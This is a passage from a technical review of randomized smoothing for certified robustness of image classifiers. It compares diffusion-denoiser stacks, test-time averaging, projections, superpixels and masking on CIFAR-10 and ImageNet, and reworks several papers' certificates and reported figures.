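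The stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, which are available to a company that owns the classifier (the white-box setting) but not to a customer who can only send images and read the answers (the black-box setting). In the black-box setting, the researchers trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, as many as 14 on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, and then attached it to the classifier they wanted to protect.

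On ImageNet, smoothing a ready-made ResNet-50 without a denoiser certified 4% of the images at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33% in the white-box setting and 31% in the black-box setting. At radius 1.0, the denoiser certified 14% and 12%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images certified 52% at radius 0.5 and 39% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110, the white-box denoiser certified 41% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 1.0, close to the 45% and 21% achieved by training on noisy images. The black-box denoiser certified only 20% and 13%. Denoising helped classifiers that were almost useless under noise, but defenders who could retrain the classifier still did better by retraining it.

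Salman and colleagues also certified four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about their models. The denoisers raised certified accuracy on all four. To save money, the researchers tested only 100 images and sent 100 noisy copies of each. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, 100 votes cannot certify a radius above 0.38, and larger radii would require thousands of paid queries per image.

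### A diffusion model as the denoiser

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. It is usually used to generate images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put published diffusion models in front of published classifiers as denoisers, without training anything. Lee (2021) had tried the same idea with weaker diffusion models and certified 41% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

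The noise needs a small conversion first. A diffusion model trains on images of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

The timestep t indexes the noise strength, and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The image shrinks as the noise increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the defender multiplies the noisy copy by √α_t. Its noise then has variance α_t σ², which matches the training data when α_t σ² = 1 − α_t, or

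σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

Since α_t decreases with t, only one timestep t* satisfies α_t* = 1/(1 + σ²). The denoiser receives √α_t* · (x + δ) and t*, which specifies the noise level.

These diffusion models also take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale is therefore 1.0 on the model's scale. The formula then gives α_t = 0.5, and the defender multiplies the noisy copy by 0.71. A radius computed on the model's scale must be halved before it can be compared with other results.

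On ImageNet, the researchers combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier that correctly classifies 88.6% of clean images. They certified 1,000 images, using 10,000 votes per image.

| Noise level σ | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
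| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method, and 38 points above the white-box denoiser of 2020. Much of this gain comes from a stronger classifier with more training data. The advantage shrinks as the radius grows. The comparison by Carlini and colleagues lists an earlier method that certified slightly more than theirs at radius 1.5 (39.8%) and radius 2.0 (30.4%), although they write that they beat noise-trained networks at radii up to 2. At radius 3.0 the earlier method certified 23.4% and theirs certified 13.1%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model produces features of the wrong class under heavy noise.

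On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with 100,000 votes per image, a ready-made diffusion model (50 million parameters) and vision transformer classifier (87 million) certified 76.7% of images at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0. The best noise-trained network certified 74.9%, 63.4%, 51.9% and 39.6% at the same radii, so the ready-made models were ahead only at the smallest radius.

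The diffusion model did much better than the custom denoisers partly because it learns many noise levels at once. The researchers trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how often the transformer correctly classified a single denoised copy. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together, and 72.3% with one trained on the usual full range. At σ = 1.0, the corresponding figures were 35.5%, 43.0% and 44.8%. Salman's group had trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, which these results suggest is a handicap even at that level.

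Denoising the copies takes much more computing time than classifying them. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image and 11 seconds to classify them with a ResNet-50, so the diffusion model accounts for 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Carlini's system processed 825 copies per second. At that rate, 100,000 copies take two minutes per image, and the full test set takes about 14 days of GPU time for each noise level.

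### More than one denoising step

All these results used the diffusion model once per noisy copy. When the same model generates a picture, it runs hundreds of times. Each time, it predicts the clean image, blends the prediction with the current noisy one and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini's group stopped after the first prediction, which saves time, and found that this also made the classifier more accurate. The noisy copy contains all the information the denoiser has about the original, and each addition of fresh noise destroys some of it. The model then fills the gaps with invented detail. In their examples at σ = 1.0, one step gave blurred pictures that were mostly faithful to the original, while the full process gave sharp pictures that sometimes showed something else.

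Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, found a use for this invention. Suppose that x̃ is the noisy copy and p(z) is the density of natural images at z. By Bayes' rule, an ideal multi-step process returns the image z with a probability density proportional to

p(z) · exp(−‖z − x̃‖²/(2σ²))

Each run therefore draws one of the natural images that could have produced the noisy copy, favouring those that are common and close to it. A single draw may belong to the wrong class, but a vote over many draws will usually pick the right class if most of the plausible images belong to it.

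DensePure runs the reverse process 40 times on each noisy copy, with 10 steps per run, and classifies the 40 results. The majority class counts as a single vote in the smoothing. The certificate holds whether or not the theory about natural images is right. With the same diffusion model and classifier as Carlini's, DensePure reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 77.8% at radius 0.5, 67.0% at 1.0, 54.6% at 1.5, 42.2% at 2.0 and 25.8% at 3.0. When Xiao's group ran the one-step method themselves, they obtained 74.0%, 59.8%, 47.0%, 31.0% and 19.0% at the same radii, about 7 points lower on average.

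The gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain. DensePure's certified accuracy was 76.6% at radius 0.25, 64.6% at 0.5, 50.4% at 0.75 and 37.4% at 1.0. When the DensePure group ran the one-step method themselves, it reached 56.2% at radius 0.5, 8.4 points lower than DensePure. But Carlini's group had published 63.0% for that method, which would reduce the gain to 1.6 points at radius 0.5, and their figures would leave no gain at 0.25. At radii 0.75 and 1.0, DensePure is about 5 points ahead even of the published figures.

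Xiao and colleagues found that using more steps per run raised certified accuracy when they took a vote over the runs, but lowered it when they did not. They suggest that extra steps improve the image but also add randomness, so a single run is more likely to land in a region of the wrong class. More runs helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 40.

Voting over repeated runs can enlarge the radius because it makes the most likely class on each noisy copy even more likely to be returned. Suppose there are two classes, and a single run on a noisy copy returns the right one with probability 0.7. The majority of 40 runs is then right more than 99% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only about 7% of the time. Images gain radius if single runs are usually right on most of their noisy copies, but other images can lose the correct answer altogether.

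Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, when they tested a version of DensePure with 20 evenly spaced timesteps on 250 ImageNet images. At σ = 1.5, going from one run to five raised the share of images with a correct answer and a positive radius from 40.0% to 45.6%. But the share on which the leading class was correct, whether or not its lead was large enough to certify, fell from 58.0% to 55.2%. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising certified 62.0% of images at radius 0, while the multi-step process certified 57.6% with one run and 61.6% with five. With 250 images, these figures have a standard error of about 3 points, so the safest conclusion is that five runs of the much slower process brought no gain at σ = 1.0.

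DensePure evaluates the diffusion model 40 × 10 = 400 times per noisy copy, while one-step denoising evaluates it once. At the speed that Zhang's group measured, 10,000 votes on one ImageNet image would take about 61 hours. Xiao's group report that 10 runs of 2 steps still give useful certificates. This smaller setting would take about three hours.

Extra denoising steps may be harmful mainly because they add fresh noise. Carlini's group also tried a deterministic sampler, which refines the image over 18 steps without adding noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on single noisy copies from 35.8% to 53.8% for a Wide-ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the larger transformer. At σ = 0.25, the gains were 3.7 and 1.2 percentage points, respectively. The sampler evaluates the diffusion model 35 times per copy, and the researchers did not report certified accuracy for it.

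### Guiding the denoiser with the image

In every design so far, the denoiser reads one noisy copy and never sees the image again. Shpilevskiy and colleagues let it consult the image repeatedly. Their process starts from pure noise, and at each step the diffusion model predicts a clean picture x̂. The process then moves the prediction towards the received image x:

x̂ ← (1 − s)x̂ + s·x

The guidance scale s was 0.8 or 0.9. Blending and fresh noise follow as usual.

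Using x inside the denoiser would normally void the certificate, but it survives here because noise covers every use of x. The proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a noisy output can reveal about its input. If step t gives x a weight c_t and adds noise of level σ_t, it reveals as much as one copy of x with noise of level σ_t/c_t. The guided process may continue as long as

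Σ (c_t/σ_t)² ≤ 1/σ²

and the standard formula with noise level σ then gives the radius. This extends the rule for combining two noisy copies in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* to many steps. The algorithm keeps a separate account for each pixel, since the diffusion model chooses the noise pixel by pixel. It stops the guidance when the budget runs out, and the last steps proceed without guidance.

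The unguided last steps turned out to be a weakness. The table shows the share of the 250 ImageNet images that were classified correctly with a positive certified radius.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Guided, then unguided steps | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Guided, then unguided steps with 5 votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
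| Guided, then a single final step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

At σ = 1.0, no form of guidance beat one-step denoising. The researchers explain that one step already gives a clear picture in most cases at this level, while the unguided steps add random variation between copies. Replacing the unguided steps with a single final prediction recovered most of the loss. At σ = 1.5 and 2.0, guidance with a single final step beat one-step denoising by 6.4 and 4.4 points. The guided process reaches its last stage with less noise than a plain noisy copy has, so the final picture has more detail. But the model generates some of that detail itself, so a blurred dog may become a clear picture of a cat.

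These gains have limited practical value. A defender would choose σ = 1.5 mainly for radii near or above 3.2, the largest that σ = 1.0 can certify with 10,000 votes, but the lead over one-step denoising narrows at larger radii. The guided process also evaluates the diffusion model up to 20 times per copy. The starting budget needs checking too, because the pseudocode sets it at 1/σ, whereas the proof requires 1/σ². This may be only a misprint. If the experiments used 1/σ, the process had 1.5 times the permitted budget at σ = 1.5 and twice that permitted at σ = 2.0, the two noise levels at which guidance appeared to help.

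### Matching the classifier to the denoised images

Another way to win votes is to leave the denoiser alone and change the classifier. A ready-made classifier has learned from clean photographs, and a denoised copy is not quite one. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the output of one-step denoising as

x + σ(ε − ε̂)

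where ε is the noise that the defender added, scaled to standard deviation 1, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. The error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. Statisticians call such a difference between training inputs and actual inputs covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with the noise level, both in the l2 norm and on a measure of visual similarity.

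The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. Carlini's group did this on CIFAR-10, and the weaker classifier improved more. The certified accuracy of a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5, and from 26.1% to 36.4% at radius 1.0. That of the vision transformer, which was trained on a larger dataset, rose from 63.0% to 65.5% and from 32.1% to 35.5% at the same radii.

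Hedayatnia's group argue that random noise seldom produces the worst denoising errors, so during training they search for noise that does. They add random noise to an image, denoise the noisy copy, and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the noise. They then move every noise value a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, denoise again, and train the classifier on the result with the image's true label. One such move per image was enough for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments. Training is slower because the gradient has to pass through the diffusion model, but certification takes the same amount of computation as before.

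With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Classifier behind the same denoiser | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned on random denoised copies | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the worst denoised copies | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, and the search for bad cases adds 4 to 6 points at radii of 0.5 and above. At σ = 0.25, it lowered standard accuracy from 79.0% to 76.4%. The group certified 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

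On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a BEiT classifier with 87 million parameters and reached certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0, 56% at 1.5, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 68%, 59%, 49%, 39% and 22% at the same radii. These figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of between 4 and 5 percentage points. Their method scored higher at all five radii, so a real gain is likely, but its size is uncertain.

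Their average certified radii (ACRs) need correcting before comparison with other work. They report 1.367 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, but their formula counts wrong answers as zero, which limits the average to 1.26. This is because 79% of the images were correct and none can have a radius above 1.60. They probably averaged over the correct images only, in which case the ACR under their formula is about 1.08, compared with 1.00 for ordinary fine-tuning.

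DiffSmooth, by Zhang and colleagues, instead adapts the images to a classifier already trained to tolerate noise. Putting a diffusion model in front of such a classifier did not help much, probably because the denoised copies no longer contained the noise it was trained on. DiffSmooth therefore adds a step called local smoothing. It makes several versions of each denoised copy, each with new noise weaker than the first, averages the classifier's confidence in each class across these versions, and counts the top class as one vote.

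The design adds little computation because it repeats only the classification. On their timings, ten locally noised versions of each copy would add about 100 seconds to a certification that already takes 564 seconds. Shpilevskiy's group object that DiffSmooth relies on much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing and call this risky against an adversary. Zhang's group need assumptions to prove that denoised copies land near the original image, but the certificate holds without them because everything after the first addition of noise depends only on the noisy copy.

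Zhang's group report headline results of 53.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.5 and 48.2% at radius 1.0. Any image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0, so the two figures cannot come from the same classifier, and one of them may be listed with the wrong radius. On CIFAR-10 they report 59.2% at radius 0.5, below the 63.0% of the ready-made one-step stack, and 43.6% at radius 1.0, well above the stack's 32.1%. This pattern fits the design, since noise-trained classifiers were already stronger at large radii.

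### The highest certified figures

The next table gives ImageNet results for the main stacks, with the best noise level for each radius.

| ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, white-box | 33% | 14% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues, ready-made | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
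| Xiao and colleagues | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

DensePure has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Training on the worst denoised copies does better at 1.5 and 3.0, but those margins are too small to be reliable with only 100 test images. For most purposes, training on the worst denoised copies looks like the better choice, because it needs 400 times fewer evaluations of the diffusion model.

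| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, white-box | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned transformer of 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.25 and 0.5, while Hedayatnia's group lead at 0.75 and 1.0 with a much weaker classifier. None of these groups trained a large transformer on the worst denoised copies, which would be the natural next experiment.

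Small differences between the rows mean little, because the same method's results vary with who ran it and which classifier they used. One-step denoising with an off-the-shelf denoiser, for example, has reached certified accuracy of between 62% and 74% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, and between 45% and 63% on CIFAR-10.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from December 2025, is newer than all of these but does not raise the highest certified accuracy. It aims to cover all radii with a single adaptive system, whereas each row in the tables above uses different noise levels as the radius grows. With a fine-tuned classifier, it certified 60.6% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same experiments, a fixed σ of 0.5 with a ready-made classifier certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii and nothing at 2.0. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 votes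 took the adaptive system 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for a fixed noise level.

Two papers from 2026 address the amount of computation sampling requires, and neither reports a higher figure for a denoiser-based stack. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It gives certified accuracy for the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so its figures don't belong in these tables. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by building networks with a proven limit on their sensitivity to input changes. It states that diffusion denoisers improved smoothing further, but describes thousands of network evaluations per image as prohibitive.

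## Certification experiments: crops, projections, masks and shaped noise

A large denoiser can help the classifier label more noisy copies correctly, but it takes a lot of computation. Researchers have also tried methods that need less, such as classifying several crops of each noisy copy, discarding directions in which photographs hardly vary, averaging neighbouring pixels, masking the background and fitting the noise to the image. Averaging over flips and crops raised the average certified radius (ACR) by about 10% on CIFAR-10, with a valid certificate. Researchers reported much larger gains for two of the other methods, but the certificates do not cover the systems they ran.

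### Averaging over flips and crops

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) averaged a classifier's scores over an image, its mirror image, up to four crops of the image and the mirror images of those crops. To make a crop on CIFAR-10, they added a black border four pixels wide and cut out a window of the original size, which shifts the picture by a few pixels. They chose the crop positions at random once and then kept them fixed.

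Smoothing applies the averaging to each noisy copy, and all the views of that copy together produce one vote. The views share the same noise and the defence does not use the received image, so the standard certificate holds with the full radius R. At σ = 0.5, averaging raised the ACR of a ResNet-18 trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images by about 10%, and that of a network trained with SmoothAdv, a 2019 method of training on adversarially perturbed images with noise added, by 7%. Certified accuracy rose at every radius and at all three noise levels tested (0.12, 0.25 and 0.5), and neither network needed retraining.

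In uncertified tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the same group found that the choice of views affects accuracy. A network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, classified 53.1% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Averaging over flips and crops raised this to 55.5%, while averaging over blurred versions, which were not used in training, lowered it to between 45.7% and 50.2%. For a network trained without crops, adding them at test time lowered accuracy from 48.6% to between 41.4% and 47.0%.

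Pérez and colleagues conclude that a transformation helps if and only if the network has seen it in training. But in their appendix, a network trained without flips still improved from 46.3% to 50.2% when they averaged over the image and its mirror image. It is probably enough for the transformed images to resemble the training images, as a mirrored photograph does and a shifted one with a black edge does not.

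### Why averaging enlarges the radius

The gain comes from steadier votes. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, worked this out for ensembles, which average the scores of several networks. Consider the margin, which is the score of class A minus the score of the runner-up. It varies from one noisy copy to the next, and a copy votes for A when its margin is positive. If the margin follows a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and only one rival class matters, then

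pA = Φ(m/s), and therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) = σm/s

Halving s would double the radius. Averaging k sets of scores leaves the expected margin unchanged but multiplies its variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

where ζ is the correlation between the sets. Without correlation the variance falls to 1/k, and with perfect correlation it does not fall at all. Flips and crops of one noisy copy contain the same noise, so their scores should be highly correlated. Nine views with a correlation of 0.8, for example, would increase the radius by 10%, which is about what Pérez's group measured. If m is negative, the same averaging makes the copies agree more firmly on the wrong class.

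Averaging raises the true value of pA, whereas drawing more noisy copies only brings the estimate closer to the true value. In an example with 1,000 votes, replacing one network with an ensemble of 50 increased the expected radius by 191%. Giving the single network 50 times as many votes increased it by only 28%.

The table gives the average certified radii that Horváth and colleagues measured on 500 images from each dataset.

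| Dataset and ensemble | Training | One network | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, ten ResNet-110s | Noisy images | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, ten ResNet-110s | SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, three ResNet-50s | Noisy images | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, three ResNet-50s | SmoothAdv | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

SmoothAdv networks gained less from ensembling, as they did from flips and crops, probably because their training already makes the scores steadier under noise. On CIFAR-10, flips and crops of a single network trained on noisy images gave about half the gain of ten separately trained networks. With SmoothAdv, flips and crops gave a 7% gain and the ensemble gave 3%. The two groups used different architectures, so the comparison is rough.

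Horváth's group limited the extra computation by certifying in stages. If the defender only needs to know whether the radius reaches a preset target, 100 votes are often enough, and only the difficult images go on to batches of 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. Dividing the failure probability α among the stages preserves the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the number of votes by a factor of up to 55.

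Averaging also works behind a denoiser, and ensembles of denoised classifiers had an ACR up to 17% higher than their best member. Flips and crops would add little running time there, because the denoiser, which takes most of the time, needs to run only once per copy. Neither group tested crops behind a denoiser.

### Fresh noise for every patch

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) reports far larger gains from what looks like the same idea. The method enlarges a CIFAR-10 image to 36 by 36 pixels, cuts out 25 overlapping patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and combines the classifier's scores over the patches by taking either the mean or the maximum for each class. With SmoothAdv networks at σ = 0.5, taking the mean raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 31% to 66%. Horváth's ten SmoothAdv networks gained less than two percentage points at the same radius and noise level.

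The two crop methods differ in when they add the noise. Pérez et al. add noise to the image and then cut out the views, whereas Joshi et al. cut patches from the received image and then add independent noise to each patch. A pixel near the centre appears in all 25 of these patches, so the classifier receives 25 independent noisy readings of it. Together these are as informative as one reading with noise of level σ/5, but the reported radius assumes noise of level σ.

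The rule for transformations of the received image covers this algorithm, but the corollary in the paper does not, because it applies to noise on the image itself. The transformation turns one image into 25 patches. A change near the centre of the image appears in every patch, which multiplies its l2 norm by √25 = 5, and enlarging the image from 32 to 36 pixels multiplies it by a further 1.125 or so. L is therefore about 5.6, and the valid radius is R/5.6. The table applies this correction to the group's results on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using the best noise level for each radius.

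| SmoothAdv networks on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 73% | 58% | 40% | 31% |
| Mean over 25 patches, as reported | 82% | 79% | 76% | 66% |
| Mean over 25 patches, corrected | about 62% | about 38% | 0% | 0% |

After the correction, the patches do worse than ordinary smoothing at every radius. They cannot beat it because, by the variance calculation, averaging over 25 patches with fully independent noise multiplies the reported radius by at most 5. The correction removes that full factor of 5. The ImageNet experiments used up to 16 patches per image and have the same problem.

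The reported ACRs need a second correction. Joshi and colleagues report 2.665 for the mean version on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. But only 57% of the images were classified correctly, and no image can have a nominal radius above 3.81, so the average cannot exceed 2.17 if misclassified images count as zero.

They also state a theorem that the maximum version always certifies a radius at least as large as ordinary smoothing does. The proof shows that taking the maximum over patches cannot lower the score of class A. It does not account for the maximum also raising the scores of other classes, which can make A lose votes.

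Adding the noise to the image before cutting the patches would make the reported radii valid. The method would then be almost the same as that of Pérez's group, and its gains would probably be similar.

### Discarding directions in which images hardly vary

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a few hundred numbers can describe a CIFAR-10 image almost as well as its full 3,072 pixel values. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. Projecting a noisy image onto the leading directions keeps most of the picture and removes most of the noise, because the noise is spread evenly over all directions.

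In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) keep 200 of the 1,024 directions in each colour channel of CIFAR-10. They add noise only within these directions and prove that this gives the same smoothed classifier as adding noise to the whole image and then projecting each noisy copy onto them. The projection is therefore part of the base classifier, and the usual certificate applies.

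The noise that remains after the projection has less than half its original length. A defender could thus multiply σ by √(1,024/200), or 2.26, without more noise reaching the network than it would without the projection. But noise in the kept directions does more harm than noise in the others because it obscures the picture itself. The researchers found the best compromise at about half that factor, only 1.13 times the original noise level.

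One experiment compared projection-based smoothing with SmoothAdv on a ResNet-32. Among models that certified at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, the best standard accuracy was about 65% with the projection and 50% without it. At very small radii, ordinary smoothing did better because the projection removes some detail. In principle, a network could learn to ignore the discarded directions by itself, so the projection mainly makes training easier.

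A projection can also help when the adversary has an l-infinity limit. Ordinary smoothing turns an l2 radius R into an l-infinity radius of R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, because a perturbation that changes every value by c has an l2 norm of c√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4. With a projection, only the part of the perturbation in the kept directions counts. Awasthi and colleagues chose directions for which this part is short and proved that 30.2 can replace 55.4, which makes the l-infinity radius 1.8 times as large for the same R. The guarantee covers limited changes to the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image, which JPEG compression also uses, and does not carry over to pixel values.

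Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use a similar system that keeps 450 directions, and study the shape of the region it certifies. The prediction cannot change for any perturbation δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

where Uᵀδ is the part of δ in the kept directions. In those directions the region is a ball of radius R. In the discarded directions it extends until the pixel values leave their permitted range, so the region is a cylinder.

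A two-dimensional example shows how the volume can grow without improving the worst case. In a square with sides of length 1, a disc of radius 0.1 has an area of about 0.03. A strip that extends 0.1 to either side of a line across the square has an area of 0.2, more than six times as much. The nearest edge is still 0.1 from the centre, so an adversary who can choose the direction needs no larger a perturbation to leave the strip than to leave the disc.

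In d dimensions, with p of them kept, the volume of the cylinder inside the cube of valid images is at least

π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1) × R^p × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d − p)

The first two factors give the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius R, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The third factor is the space left in the discarded directions, and t measures how far the image lies from the centre of the cube. The volume of a ball of fixed radius shrinks very fast as the dimension grows, so a ball loses far less volume in 450 dimensions than in 3,072.

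On CIFAR-10, the median certified volume was 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ with the projection and 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ with ordinary smoothing, and standard accuracy was 85.8% and 87.8% respectively. The certified volume with the projection was also larger than that of ANCER, which fits the noise to each image, by a factor of 10⁷⁰⁶. This comparison favoured ANCER, because Pfrommer and colleagues let it choose the noise separately for every test image, without the memory of earlier images that its certificates require.

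These factors are so large because the volumes are measured in 3,072 dimensions, where doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 10⁹²⁵. The gain over ordinary smoothing, a factor of 10¹²⁰², is equivalent to multiplying a ball's radius by 2.5. The l2 radii, however, were similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

The extra volume helps only against adversaries who use the discarded directions. Pfrommer's group tested such an attack on a network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images, confining the perturbation to the lowest-variance directions, which together account for 1% of the variation between images. The attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one when its l-infinity limit was roughly four times as large. The projection therefore removes a real weakness, although an adversary can succeed with smaller perturbations in the directions that remain.

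### Averaging within superpixels

PCA discards the same directions for every image, whereas *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) adapts its averaging to each image's content. A standard algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and every pixel takes the mean colour of its group. Averaging n pixels reduces the noise from σ to σ/√n. Objects in a noisy picture become easier to recognise, but fine detail is lost.

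The certified region depends on how the groups are chosen. If they are the same for all images, the averaging is a projection, and the certified region is a cylinder as before. If the algorithm finds new groups in each noisy copy, the grouping is part of the base classifier and the usual radius R holds. The paper describes the classifier as partitioning the noisy pixels, which fits this case. But if the algorithm finds the groups in the received image and uses them for all the copies, an adversary can alter the groups.

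Goli and Farnia state a theorem for partitions that depend on the image. If A(x) is the matrix that averages within the groups found in x, they require that

‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − x′‖

for any two images, with a fixed rate ρ. The theorem then guarantees the prediction whenever ‖A(x)δ‖ is at most (1 − ρ)R.

The condition is almost impossible to meet. An image can be divided into groups in only finitely many ways, so as x moves, A either stays the same or jumps, and at a jump no finite ρ is large enough. The theorem therefore applies only if the groups never change, and that case does not require a new theorem. Restricting the adversary to 8-bit images does not solve the problem. A single step of 1/255 in one value can move a pixel between two groups of 11, which changes A by about 0.4. This makes ρ about 100, so 1 − ρ is negative.

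The proof in the appendix also gives a different bound, (1 + 3ρ)‖δ‖ ≤ R, and assumes that the image's l2 norm is at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image with all values at 0.5 has an l2 norm of 27.7.

The measured gains do not depend on this theorem if the superpixel algorithm runs on each noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 35.1% to between 51.9% and 55.0%, depending on the algorithm. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 58.5% to between 64.3% and 72.2%. The results table omits the radius and noise level, so these figures can't be compared directly with other work.

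The baseline was probably weak too, because the classifiers were standard pretrained ResNet-18s, apparently not trained on noisy images, and such networks do badly under heavy noise. In that setting, superpixels act as a simple denoiser that needs no training. Goli and Farnia do not compare superpixels with a trained denoiser, so we don't know whether they would add anything to one.

### Two noisy looks and a mask

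Superpixels simplify the whole picture, including parts that are irrelevant to its class. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu and colleagues try to remove those parts with a mask. For each vote, the system goes through three steps:

1. Add noise of level σ₁ to the received image x. From the result, a network computes a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the d values in the image.
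2. Multiply x by the mask and add noise of level σ₂‖w‖/√d.
3. Take a weighted average of the two noisy images and classify it.

The second step returns to the received image after the first has already revealed something about it. The certificate has to account for both looks, and Lyu's group do this with f-differential privacy. This theory imagines an observer who sees an output and has to decide whether the input was x or x + δ. The observer can mistake x for x + δ, with probability a, or x + δ for x. The function f(a) is the lowest probability of the second mistake that any test can achieve for a given a. For a single look with noise of level σ it is

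f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ), where μ = ‖δ‖/σ

The two inputs are easier to tell apart when μ is larger. If 1 − a is the vote share pA, this expression matches the worst-case vote share in Cohen and colleagues' proof, so for one look the theory gives exactly the standard radius.

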